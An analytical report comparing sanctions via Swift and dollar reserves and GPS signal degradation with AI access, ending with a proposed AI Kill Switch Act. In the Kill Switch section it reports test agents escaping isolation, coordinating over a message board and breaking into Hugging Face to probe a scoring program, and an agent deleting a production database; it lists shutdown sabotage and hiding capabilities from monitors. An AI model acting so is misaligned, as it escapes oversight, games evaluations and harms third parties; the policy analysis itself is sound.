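After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Parliament called on the EU to consider excluding Russia from Swift. European governments did not do so for another eight years. On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies announced that they would bar certain Russian banks from Swift (The National, 2022). According to a Swift notice to customers published by Finance Sweden, the EU adopted the regulation on March 1 and the ban took effect on March 12, so the banks had eleven days to prepare.

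The ban covered seven banks but left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of Russia's largest. ABA Banking Journal (2022) attributes this mainly to Europe's reliance on Russian energy. A French minister had called exclusion a "financial nuclear weapon", and European governments worried about how it would affect their own gas supply. They added Sberbank in June, and in 2025 they extended the ban for some banks from messaging to all transactions.

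The allies also stopped Russia's central bank from using roughly $300 billion of reserves it held abroad. This probably alarmed other central banks more than the Swift ban did, because losing Swift makes it harder for a bank to send money, while a freeze stops a central bank from spending its own savings.

### SPFS, Mir and CIPS

After Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in March 2014 because of American sanctions, Russia set up its own center for processing card payments, made the two companies send domestic payments through it, and introduced a national card called Mir. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards carrying their brands kept working inside the country because the Russian center handled the payments. Those cards stopped working abroad, where Mir was a poor replacement. Several Turkish banks dropped Mir after the US Treasury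 warned in September 2022 that banks supporting it could face sanctions.

Russia created its own messaging system, SPFS, in case its banks lost access to Swift, the Daily Times reports. In 2020, according to the Bank of Russia, SPFS carried nearly 13 million messages and about a fifth of the traffic between Russian banks. Swift carried about 38 million messages on an average day that year, roughly three times the Russian system's annual total. In March 2022 Iran's ambassador to Russia said that the two countries were working to connect Iranian banks to SPFS. The connection would help them trade with each other but not with other countries.

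China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, opened in 2015. It settles payments in yuan and carries payment messages, so it can replace both the dollar and Swift. The table compares the three networks using figures from the operators and central banks. A single payment can involve several messages, so the volumes are only roughly comparable.

| | Swift | SPFS | CIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Carries messages | Carries messages | Carries messages and settles payments in yuan |
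| Users | More than 11,000 | 557 in early 2024, including 159 foreign ones | About 1,700 in 2025, mostly indirect users |
| Volume | Roughly 50 million messages a day | Nearly 13 million messages in 2020 | 8.2 million payments in 2024, worth 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) |

CIPS depends heavily on Swift. Most of its users reach it through another bank, and they commonly send that bank their instructions in a Swift message. By estimates from around 2022, about 80% of CIPS payments used Swift messages. The share may have fallen since, and CIPS could carry more of the messages itself in a crisis. In ordinary times, though, CIPS reduces its users' dependence on the dollar more than their dependence on Swift.

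CIPS can grow quickly when politics makes it useful. Its activity rose by more than a third in the days around the outbreak of the Middle East war in 2026, according to the European Central Bank's *The international role of the euro* (2026). The ECB also cites reports that some ships paid in yuan through CIPS, or in crypto-assets, to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. It describes A7A5, a digital token tracking the value of the ruble that appeared in January 2025 to help move money in and out of Russia despite sanctions. Such a token can change hands without a correspondent bank that a government could order to refuse the payment.

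### What the targeted states did

In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell argues that financial sanctions make the dollar politically risky. Governments that the United States had targeted tended to hold more of their reserves in gold and to adopt policies meant to reduce their dependence on the dollar. These policies often reduced everyday use of the dollar only modestly.

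Russia shows that a government may move away from US assets before anyone cuts off its access to them. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on several Russian businessmen and their companies. Between March and May, Russia's holdings of US government bonds fell from $96 billion to $15 billion, according to US Treasury data, though nobody had yet blocked its reserves.

Russia moved much of its reserves into euros and yuan. By January 2022 it held about a third of them in euros and only 11% in dollars, and a few weeks later Europe froze the euros. Russia had protected itself against the United States by relying on US allies. Its gold and yuan remained available.

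Trade changed much more after the cut-off. Buyers used the dollar, the euro and other Western currencies to pay for more than four fifths of Russia's exports in January 2022 and about a fifth in 2024, according to the Bank of Russia. Most of this shift happened because Russian companies had lost the use of the old system, so it is weak evidence of how many users leave out of fear.

### What the bystanders did

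Countries that still have access are a better test of whether cutting off one country drives others away. Surveys suggest that many of them want fewer dollars. In a survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds, more planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next decade than to increase them (Mann, *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, 2026). La Tribune reports that only 5% of central banks' reserve managers were considering adding dollars, compared with 16% for euros and 32% for gold (*Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro*, 2026). It mentions protectionism and unstable policy as well as geopolitical tension, so fear of sanctions is only part of the explanation. In November, Hinge's *Working group minutes* (2026) described central banks as making a "cautious exit" from dollars and considering gold, shares and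 assets from emerging markets.

The move away from the dollar has been cautious. The dollar made up 56.70% of the world's foreign-exchange reserves in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18% in the first, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The share was around 70% at the turn of the century, and most of the decline came before the allies froze Russia's reserves.

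Small changes in the dollar's share of reserves may not reflect any decision to sell dollars. The IMF values all reserves in dollars, so when the euro rises, euro holdings become a larger part of the total. If a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40, a 10% rise in the euro makes the euros worth $44 and lowers the dollar's share from 60% to 57.7%, even though the bank has not bought or sold anything. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates caused nearly all of the decline in the second quarter of 2025. Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) links the latest fall to a rise in euro holdings, which exchange rates could again partly explain.

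Official reserves also leave out many of the dollars that governments control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that countries are moving dollars to state banks and pension funds rather than giving them up. China's state banks have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and Japan's public pension fund has nearly as many as the government holds in reserves. Dollars in a state bank may attract less attention, but American sanctions can still reach them.

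Gold purchases are stronger evidence that bystanders are hedging, because no foreign government can freeze gold that a country stores at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, which the ECB describes as high by historical standards. Digital Watch's *ECB says gold now exceeds US Treasuries in official reserves* reports that gold made up 27% of official reserves at the end of 2025 and US government bonds 22%.

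Much of that 27% comes from higher prices. Gold rose by about 30% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, so a bar more than doubled in value. If nothing else had changed, the same gold at the prices of two years earlier would have made up about 15% of reserves.

It is also unclear what the buyers feared, because central banks buy gold for many kinds of emergency, including an American asset freeze. Since 2022 China has bought over 350 tonnes of gold, Poland 320, Türkiye 220 and India 130. China has clear reasons to worry about American sanctions, but Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, has much more reason to worry about war. The ECB notes that the larger buyers tend to be in regions with a higher risk of conflict. After the Middle East war began, Türkiye sold or lent about 130 tonnes to defend its currency and pay for energy.

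### Weaponized interdependence

Governments can use Swift as a weapon because so many banks rely on one network. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain that global networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect.

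A state that hosts a hub also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to cooperate. In finance, Farrell and Newman expected the United States to be able to watch others and exclude them as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, they thought it could obtain information from American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut off other countries. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went beyond that limit for AI, although its legal basis was doubtful.

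Excluding users makes it harder to watch them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used Swift's data to trace money going to terrorists. The Treasury can learn much less from that data about a bank that no longer sends Swift messages. Developers of hosted AI models face the same tradeoff, because a developer that closes an account also stops seeing what that user does.

Farrell and Newman argued against an older view that mutual dependence restrains states. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected several hubs to develop and imbalances between countries to shrink. The Russian case gives that view some support. Europe spared Gazprombank at first because it needed Russian gas, and China now has a small hub of its own. But the imbalance in finance has lasted for decades, and the United States has used it many times.

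### Why a dominant supplier might bind itself

The model of economic coercion by Clayton and colleagues, introduced at the start of this report, explains why frequent use of this power can be self-defeating. Its simplest version makes four main assumptions:

- The dominant country's payment service works better as more countries use it, while a home system improves only with use at home.
- Other governments decide first how much to use each system. The dominant country then makes demands that they can accept or refuse but not negotiate.
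- A country that refuses loses the foreign service and has no time to build a better system of its own.
- There is one dominant country, and it takes as much as it can.

Suppose the foreign service is worth 100 to a country, a well-developed home system is worth 70, and a neglected one 40.

| What happens | Total value | Dominant country gets | Other country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes threats | 100 | 0 | 100 |
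| The country relies on the foreign service, with no limit on demands | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The country develops its own system and leaves | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The country stays because the dominant country can take at most 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A country that has neglected its own system will accept any demand up to 60, because refusing would leave it with only 40. A country that foresees this develops its own system in advance and keeps 70. The dominant country then gets nothing, and 30 points are lost. If the dominant country can demand at most 20%, it gets 20 and the other keeps 80, so both do better than if they separate. A limit of 35% would fail because the other country would keep only 65 and would prefer its own system.

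One country's departure can also lead others to leave. If departures reduce the value of the foreign service from 100 to 85, the remaining country gets only 68 under the 20% limit, so it leaves too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The same model can be used to estimate how much leverage a supplier has. If a supplier controls a share ω of a country's imports of some service and withdraws, the effective price of those imports is multiplied by

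(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for finance, where substitutes are poor, and at 6 for goods and other services.

| Share the supplier controls | Price multiple, finance | Price multiple, goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |

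Finance is a small part of most companies' costs, so the damage to a whole economy is much less than these multiples suggest. If finance makes up 5% of spending on inputs and a fifth of it comes from abroad, the loss under the full formula is about 13% of profits when the supplier controls 90% of the imports, and about 9% when it controls 80%. Moving a tenth of the imports to an independent supplier therefore cuts the potential loss by about a third. On this reasoning, CIPS could protect a country even if it never comes close to replacing Swift.

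Every country in the model gives in to the demands, so none is cut off, whereas Iran and Russia refused and lost access. The dominant country makes threats only for its own gain, and the model has no dangerous users or emergencies. It therefore describes how users respond to extortion, and it applies to a safety shutdown only to the extent that users can't tell the two apart.

It also assumes that the dominant country can bind itself to its promise. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organizations could help, since their rules limit powerful members too. The ECB tried something similar in February 2026 with its facility for lending euros to foreign central banks. It made the facility permanent, opened it to central banks around the world, and began granting access unless there is a reason to refuse, such as money laundering or international sanctions. This should make the euro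 more attractive to central banks that fear a shortage of euros, but it doesn't help those that fear sanctions.

### Why it is easier to leave an AI model than the dollar

The dollar's continued dominance is the best evidence against the idea that cut-offs drive users away. The United States has used financial sanctions for decades, yet in April 2025 the dollar was on one side of about 89% of foreign-exchange trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The yuan was on one side of almost 9%, and it makes up only about 2% of the world's foreign-exchange reserves.

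Network effects explain much of this. A service has network effects when each user benefits from others using it too. Swift's 11,000 users can form about 60 million pairs, while the 557 users of SPFS, the Russian system, can form about 155,000. SPFS has 5% as many users but 0.3% as many possible connections. Most of those pairs would never trade, but a bank can still reach far more users through Swift. Central banks hold dollars for a similar reason, since they can sell them quickly to almost anyone.

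Many users of the dollar may be concerned about sanctions but have no alternative to it, which would fit both the surveys and the gold purchases. The dollar's dominance therefore doesn't prove that users are unconcerned.

AI models have much weaker network effects. A company that downloads GLM-5.3 can summarize its contracts just as well if no other company uses the model. Size has other advantages. A developer with many customers can spread training costs among them and learn from how they use the model, and software makers build tools for popular models first. Clayton and colleagues mention information technology alongside finance as a field where such advantages matter. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, users everywhere benefit from its spending on training without joining a network.

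Switching AI suppliers can still be hard work, as most executives in IBM's survey said, but a company can decide to do that work without waiting for anyone else. DeepSeek's jump on Vercel's gateway in the spring of 2026 took one month, far faster than any currency has ever gained share in world reserves. An AI supplier could become harder to leave if companies' agents come to deal with one another mainly through its platform, but most current uses don't depend on that.

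Countries' tolerance of the dollar system is therefore a poor guide to how much users of AI will tolerate. In the numerical example, the country's own system was worth 70, so the dominant supplier could take up to 30% before the country left. A user who values a hosted model at 100 and a downloaded one at 95 would leave if the supplier took more than 5%. The closer the two models are in value, the more the hosted model's supplier stands to gain from an access guarantee that users believe.

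## GPS and the rival satellite systems built by Europe and China

The United States once gave users of its Global Positioning System (GPS) the kind of guarantee that Clayton and colleagues recommend. The Defense Department built the GPS satellites for its own forces, but anyone can use them for free. For most of the 1990s the government deliberately made the civilian signals less accurate. In 2000 it stopped and promised not to start again. It backed that promise in 2007 by deciding to buy satellites that couldn't degrade the signals, but Europe and China still built their own systems.

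### How Selective Availability worked

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. It needs signals from four satellites to work out where it is. The receiver sends nothing back, so the operator doesn't know who is using GPS and has no accounts to close.

The government therefore made the civilian signal less accurate for everyone at once, a practice called Selective Availability. According to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, written for the announcement in 2000, the satellites sent slightly wrong times and orbit data. Light travels 100 meters in a third of a microsecond, so tiny errors were enough to put a receiver off by about that distance. The errors kept changing, so users could not quickly average them out, but they followed a code that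 let military receivers remove them.

The United States began deliberately blurring civilian GPS signals in March 1990. It removed the added errors that September to support the forces gathering for the Gulf War and did not restore them until July 1991. In March 2002 the European Commission still insisted that the United States had interrupted GPS signals during that war, according to Agence Europe's *Commission rejects new US criticism of Galileo projects and denounces American attitude* (2002). The American record shows that civilian GPS became more accurate during the war.

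Civilians also found a way to correct the errors. In differential GPS, a receiver at a known location compares its true position with the one GPS gives, then broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard paid to run such a service while another part of the government was adding the errors.

### The end of the blurring

A 1996 presidential directive set a 2006 deadline for ending Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) announced on May 1, 2000, that the practice would end that night, giving civilian users positions up to ten times more accurate. Threat assessments had found that the change would have minimal impact on national security, and the United States had shown that it could instead deny GPS signals in a single region.

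*Galileo*, a UK Parliament briefing from December 2000, attributes the decision to stop blurring GPS signals at least partly to Europe's plans for a rival system. The directive requiring the blurring to end came three years before the Commission formally proposed Galileo, so the rival system probably didn't prompt that requirement, though it may be why the blurring ended six years early.

The satellites could still degrade their signals if a later president changed the policy. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (September 2007) announced that the next generation, GPS III, would not have the feature, which would remove "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users. A later president could reverse a policy quickly, but restoring the feature would mean replacing the satellites, which takes years.

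### What the United States kept

The United States kept the power to deny GPS to an enemy. In a March 2003 policy statement, reproduced on the government's page *Selective Availability*, it said it could prevent hostile use in a war zone without disrupting civilian use elsewhere. The British briefing describes the program behind this, NAVWAR, under which American and allied forces would use new military codes while civilian signals in the area were unavailable. The simplest way to block the civilian signals is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the faint signals from space with noise.

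For most users, local jamming was much better than Selective Availability, because it affects only people near the fighting, while Selective Availability inconvenienced sailors and surveyors all over the world every day. Jamming was worse for a government that might one day fight the United States, because it could leave that government with no GPS positions at all, whereas Selective Availability only made them uncertain by 100 meters.

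### Europe's reasons for building Galileo

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) argued for a European system fifteen months before the blurring ended. The Commission objected to relying on foreign systems for safety, feared that a monopoly supplier might start charging, and wanted European companies to share in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It had considered a joint system with the United States if Europe got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in control. The Americans refused to share control, mainly for military reasons.

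Ending Selective Availability resolved none of these concerns. Seven months later, the European Space Agency's *Europe prepares to take decision on Galileo satellite navigation system* still complained that the military operators of GPS and its Russian equivalent, GLONASS, did not guarantee uninterrupted service. The agency developed Galileo with the Commission.

Military independence was part of the argument for Galileo, although officials presented it as a civilian project. In a note reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission's transport department warned that without Galileo Europe would lose its autonomy in defense within 20 to 30 years. It also complained that an American company would not sell the processor for secure military signals separately, so European buyers had to buy the complete receiver at 10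 to 50 times the price.

In March 2002 the US State Department said it saw "no compelling need" for Galileo because GPS was free and improving. In the same statement, according to CORDIS's *'No need' for Galileo, says USA*, it said the United States would oppose anything that weakened its ability to deny signals to enemies in a crisis. This probably did not reassure Europeans who were worried about that power. On March 26 their transport ministers released €450 million to develop Galileo. The Commission promised 150,000 skilled jobs as well as autonomy and sovereignty, according to its announcement in Times Higher Education's *GALILEO finally takes off* (2002).

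The American concession weakened the commercial case for Galileo. Statewatch's *Europe*, a critical report on the ministers' decision, cites the Financial Times' view that Galileo would no longer be a huge advance on GPS. Europe had a good opportunity to give up in 2007. Talks to bring in private money had stalled by May, according to the European Parliament's *GALILEO, satellite radionavigation programme* (2007), and four months later the White House announced that it would remove the blurring from future satellites. The EU continued anyway and paid for Galileo with public money. If fear of degraded signals had been its main motive, it would probably have abandoned the project.

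Europe's independence was also harder to achieve than the plans suggested. The first two operational Galileo satellites went up on a Russian Soyuz rocket on October 21, 2011, three years after the whole system should have been running (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026, *Galileo*). Later satellites used American Falcon 9 rockets as well as European ones. A country that trains its own AI model on imported chips similarly depends on foreign suppliers.

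### BeiDou and two stories about denied signals

China began developing its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. It covered China by the end of 2000, the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the world in July 2020. The State Council Information Office's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022) describes it as part of the country's strategy for national security and economic and social development, and stresses self-reliance. In *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014) agree that China wanted to rely less on GPS, but found that support for the project inside China had not always been firm.

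Chan's South China Morning Post article *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* gives a more dramatic explanation. An unnamed retired Chinese officer told the newspaper that the army fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and lost track of the second and third. He or she blamed this on the United States denying access to GPS.

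The crisis can't be how BeiDou began, because work had started two years earlier, though it could have persuaded China to build a larger system. Selective Availability can't explain what happened to the missiles either. The US government says it could only blur the signal worldwide, and although the government isn't a neutral source, the satellites' altitude supports the claim. A GPS satellite orbits at 20,200 kilometers, where about 38% of the Earth's surface is in view, so tampering with its signal over Taiwan would also have disturbed receivers in Japan and across much of Asia. Local jamming or a fault in the missiles is possible, but one anonymous recollection isn't enough to tell which.

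The South China Morning Post has also linked BeiDou to the Yinhe, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States wrongly suspected in 1993 of carrying materials for chemical weapons. The date fits better, but Chinese accounts that say Washington cut off the ship's GPS have the same technical problem, because a satellite can't withhold a broadcast from one ship.

A similar story in India is that the United States denied the country GPS during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and that India built its own regional system in response. Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for an Indian defense institute, found no official public information that any denial took place. He dates the start of India's system to around 2010, more than a decade after the war. Chauhan (2024) reports that a retired air vice marshal recalled Indian fighter aircraft carrying GPS for the first time in that war, which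 is hard to reconcile with a complete cut-off. The United States might have refused India the more precise military signal, but this is a guess.

Even doubtful stories about GPS being cut off can make users worry about losing access if they believe them. Chinese planners had a firmer reason to worry, because the American president had said publicly that the United States could deny GPS to a region.

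### The 2004 agreement

By late 2001 the dispute with Europe had narrowed to radio frequencies. Europe planned to give Galileo an encrypted signal for police, defense and other government users, on some of the same frequencies as the new GPS military signal. The overlap would have prevented American forces from jamming the Galileo signal without disrupting their own. The Pentagon wrote to European defense ministries to object.

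The two sides settled the matter on June 26, 2004, in an agreement that formally entered into force in December 2011. *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) specifies the shape of each signal. All the signals in the table center on 1,575.42 megahertz (MHz) but spread their energy differently.

| Signal | Where most of its energy lies |
|---|---|
| Civilian GPS and open Galileo | Within about 2 MHz of the center |
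| New GPS military signal | About 10 MHz to either side |
| Galileo's encrypted government signal | About 15 MHz to either side |

A jammer aimed at the center blocks the open signals of both systems but leaves the two protected ones mostly unaffected. American or European forces can therefore deny navigation to an opponent in a war zone while keeping their own. The agreement requires the systems to be compatible everywhere except "locally to areas of military operations". It also forbids either side from restricting the use of its open service except for national security.

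This is a fairly weak guarantee of access. Each side decides for itself what its national security requires, consultation is the main remedy in a dispute, and either side can leave the agreement on a year's notice. But the agreement gave both governments a say in the design. If one wants to change its signals, it must notify the other, which has three months to raise concerns.

Europe also kept the power to switch off its own system. An early version of ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* promised that the system would operate at all times "except in the direst emergency". European governments evidently accepted that somebody might have to deny satellite signals in an emergency, as long as they made that decision for their own system.

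### What users gained

Drivers and phone owners never had to choose between the systems. They got a backup without doing anything and kept using GPS. The Taipei Times reported in 2018 that Qualcomm, the largest maker of smartphone chips, had long supported BeiDou, and that most Samsung phones used it alongside GPS.

Users also got better positions by combining GPS with Galileo. A receiver needs four satellites to fix its position. If eight GPS satellites are above the horizon and tall buildings hide five, only three remain, but a second system of the same size would bring the total to six. The two systems keep slightly different time, so a receiver would normally need a fifth satellite to work out the difference, but under the 2004 agreement each system broadcasts it. ESA also expects better coverage in northern Europe, where GPS is weaker, according to a later version of its *Why Europe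 needs Galileo*.

A second satellite system protects users if the operator of the first turns it off or its satellites fail. It protects them much less against jamming, because open Galileo and civilian GPS share a center frequency and one jammer can block both. The shared frequency also makes it easier to build a receiver that uses both.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

GPS was free, so Europe had no fees to save by building Galileo, although the Commission did worry about future ones. This makes fear of dependence easier to see here than in the June 2026 data on open-weight models, where low prices could explain most of the shift. Industrial policy complicates the Galileo case, however, because Europe also wanted a satellite industry, which no American promise about signals could have provided.

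A rival navigation system also takes decades to build and costs billions. BeiDou needed 26 years to reach global service. Galileo's estimated cost rose from €2.2–2.9 billion in 1999 to at least €3.6 billion in 2002, before any of its satellites had flown. The spending continues after launch because satellites wear out. ESA's *New brain for Galileo* (2026) describes work on twelve second-generation satellites. The United States could make GPS less accurate for a decade without losing many users because they had almost no alternative. By contrast, a company that distrusts the supplier of a hosted AI model can download another model within a week.

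Moving from GPS to Galileo also does little to reduce oversight, unlike moving from a hosted AI model to a private copy. Nobody monitors what people do with GPS, and Galileo still has an operator that can turn it off.

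## The proposed AI Kill Switch Act and similar rules

Commerce officials used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because the United States had no law on stopping an AI model in an emergency. Six weeks later, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The act could reassure customers if its rules made a cut-off rarer or less damaging than the one in June, but it would also give a second department the power to order one.

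### The break-in at Hugging Face

The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of emergency stops, draws on later investigations to describe the incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards for the test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring program worked, although early accounts had described a single system looking for the answers to its test.

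Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A legal power to order a shutdown would have been little use in those four days, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, and Hugging Face, which had the evidence, had no control over OpenAI's computers.

The break-in explains the bill's timing better than its contents. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses the problems behind both the break-in and the June order, but the bill's text doesn't clearly cover either.

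### Who would have to keep a switch

The act would apply only to models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, measured at American cloud prices. It would cover a company only if it runs such a model, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

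The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The act could not have applied to it before 2027 if officials counted each model separately, but it could have applied from the first day if they treated all Claude models as one technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, would write the detailed rules, so CISA would have to settle such points. It would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules and would update them every year.

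A company covered by the act would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. The company might slow the model down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, much like the last of these measures. But CISA could still decide not to require any of them.

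Perez's research gives some support to requiring the technical ability in advance. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. According to their classifications, nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. In incidents involving agents or physical harm, where somebody might have stopped the system, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means. For economic and informational harms, it was more often a lack of legal authority.

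### What counts as an incident

DHS could order a company to act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
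- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. Its definition of loss of control is especially broad. In an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. This was a disaster for the company and hardly a national emergency, but it might well meet that definition if the model were large enough.

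All four definitions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which a developer provokes bad behavior to find a model's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also already on sale. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", so a legal dispute over the exclusion could last much longer than the emergency did.

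The exclusion has a good reason behind it, because companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the bill could protect testing just as well by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

The June order would have failed the bill's test more clearly. Amazon's researchers had shown what Fable 5 could do with its safeguards bypassed, but nobody had died, lost $100 million or lost control of the model. The sponsors say in their press release that the bill deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but its text lets DHS act only after an incident. This should reassure customers who fear another order like June's, but it also means that officials who saw an attack coming would have to wait for it or use a different law.

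### How an order would work

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, would decide after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order could include any of the four actions a company must be able to take, as long as it was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu goes further in his op-ed, promising to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill doesn't require officials to try lesser measures before a full shutdown, though a court might find an unnecessary shutdown disproportionate.

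The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and operating records. Where practicable, it would also have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them. CISA would then check that the company had complied, and DHS would report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

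Under the bill, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $178 million a day in July, so the maximum fine would have been about 11% of its revenue. A company determined to keep its main product running could afford that for a while, but the attorney general could also ask a court to make it obey. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of finding it, so a company might not be fined for a kill switch that failed in an emergency.

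### The gap for open-weight models

Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He is right about most of them. The act would not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because it doesn't offer a hosted service, or a company that runs its own copy for its own staff, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else.

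The bill contains no exemption for open-weight models. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting one of the largest open-weight models would meet every test for coverage, even if another company had made the model. Few hosts, if any, are likely to earn that much from a single open-weight model. Whenever CISA updated its definitions, it would have to consider how developers make weights available, so it could try to bring publishers of weights under the act without another vote in Congress.

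One response to the gap is to include open-weight models from the start. But no publisher can shut off copies that users have already downloaded, so for the largest commercial models the duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights. American developers would have to obey, but the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that CISA has little power over. Users could still get a model they can keep, but it would more often be Chinese.

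Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" for this reason and suggested that an "alert system" might cover them later. A publisher could meet a duty to report incidents more easily than a duty to stop them, but it would learn of an incident only if somebody told it. Hosting companies can see more, and if Congress lowered the revenue test for them, the act would reach many users of the largest open-weight models.

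The alternative is to accept the gap because hosted models are the most capable. Lieu argued that action was urgent because closed models were already breaking into other companies' systems, and by then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. His argument is strong where the danger comes from a developer's own agents, since OpenAI's test agents would have been just as dangerous if half its customers had moved to DeepSeek.

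The case for the bill is weaker when the danger comes from customers. An attacker who expects to lose a hosted account can download a model roughly half a year behind the best, and the bill would do nothing about that copy. Many honest users would become independent of DHS in the same way. The bill would make it easier to stop accidents at the leading companies, but it would also give some customers another reason to leave them.

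### California's plan and other proposals

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to draw up AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch. Five days later, Newsom named four experts to advise on it. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), the state was also considering placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

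The recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies would need independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), a CalMatters report, adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. California now allows 15 days, as would Lieu's bill.

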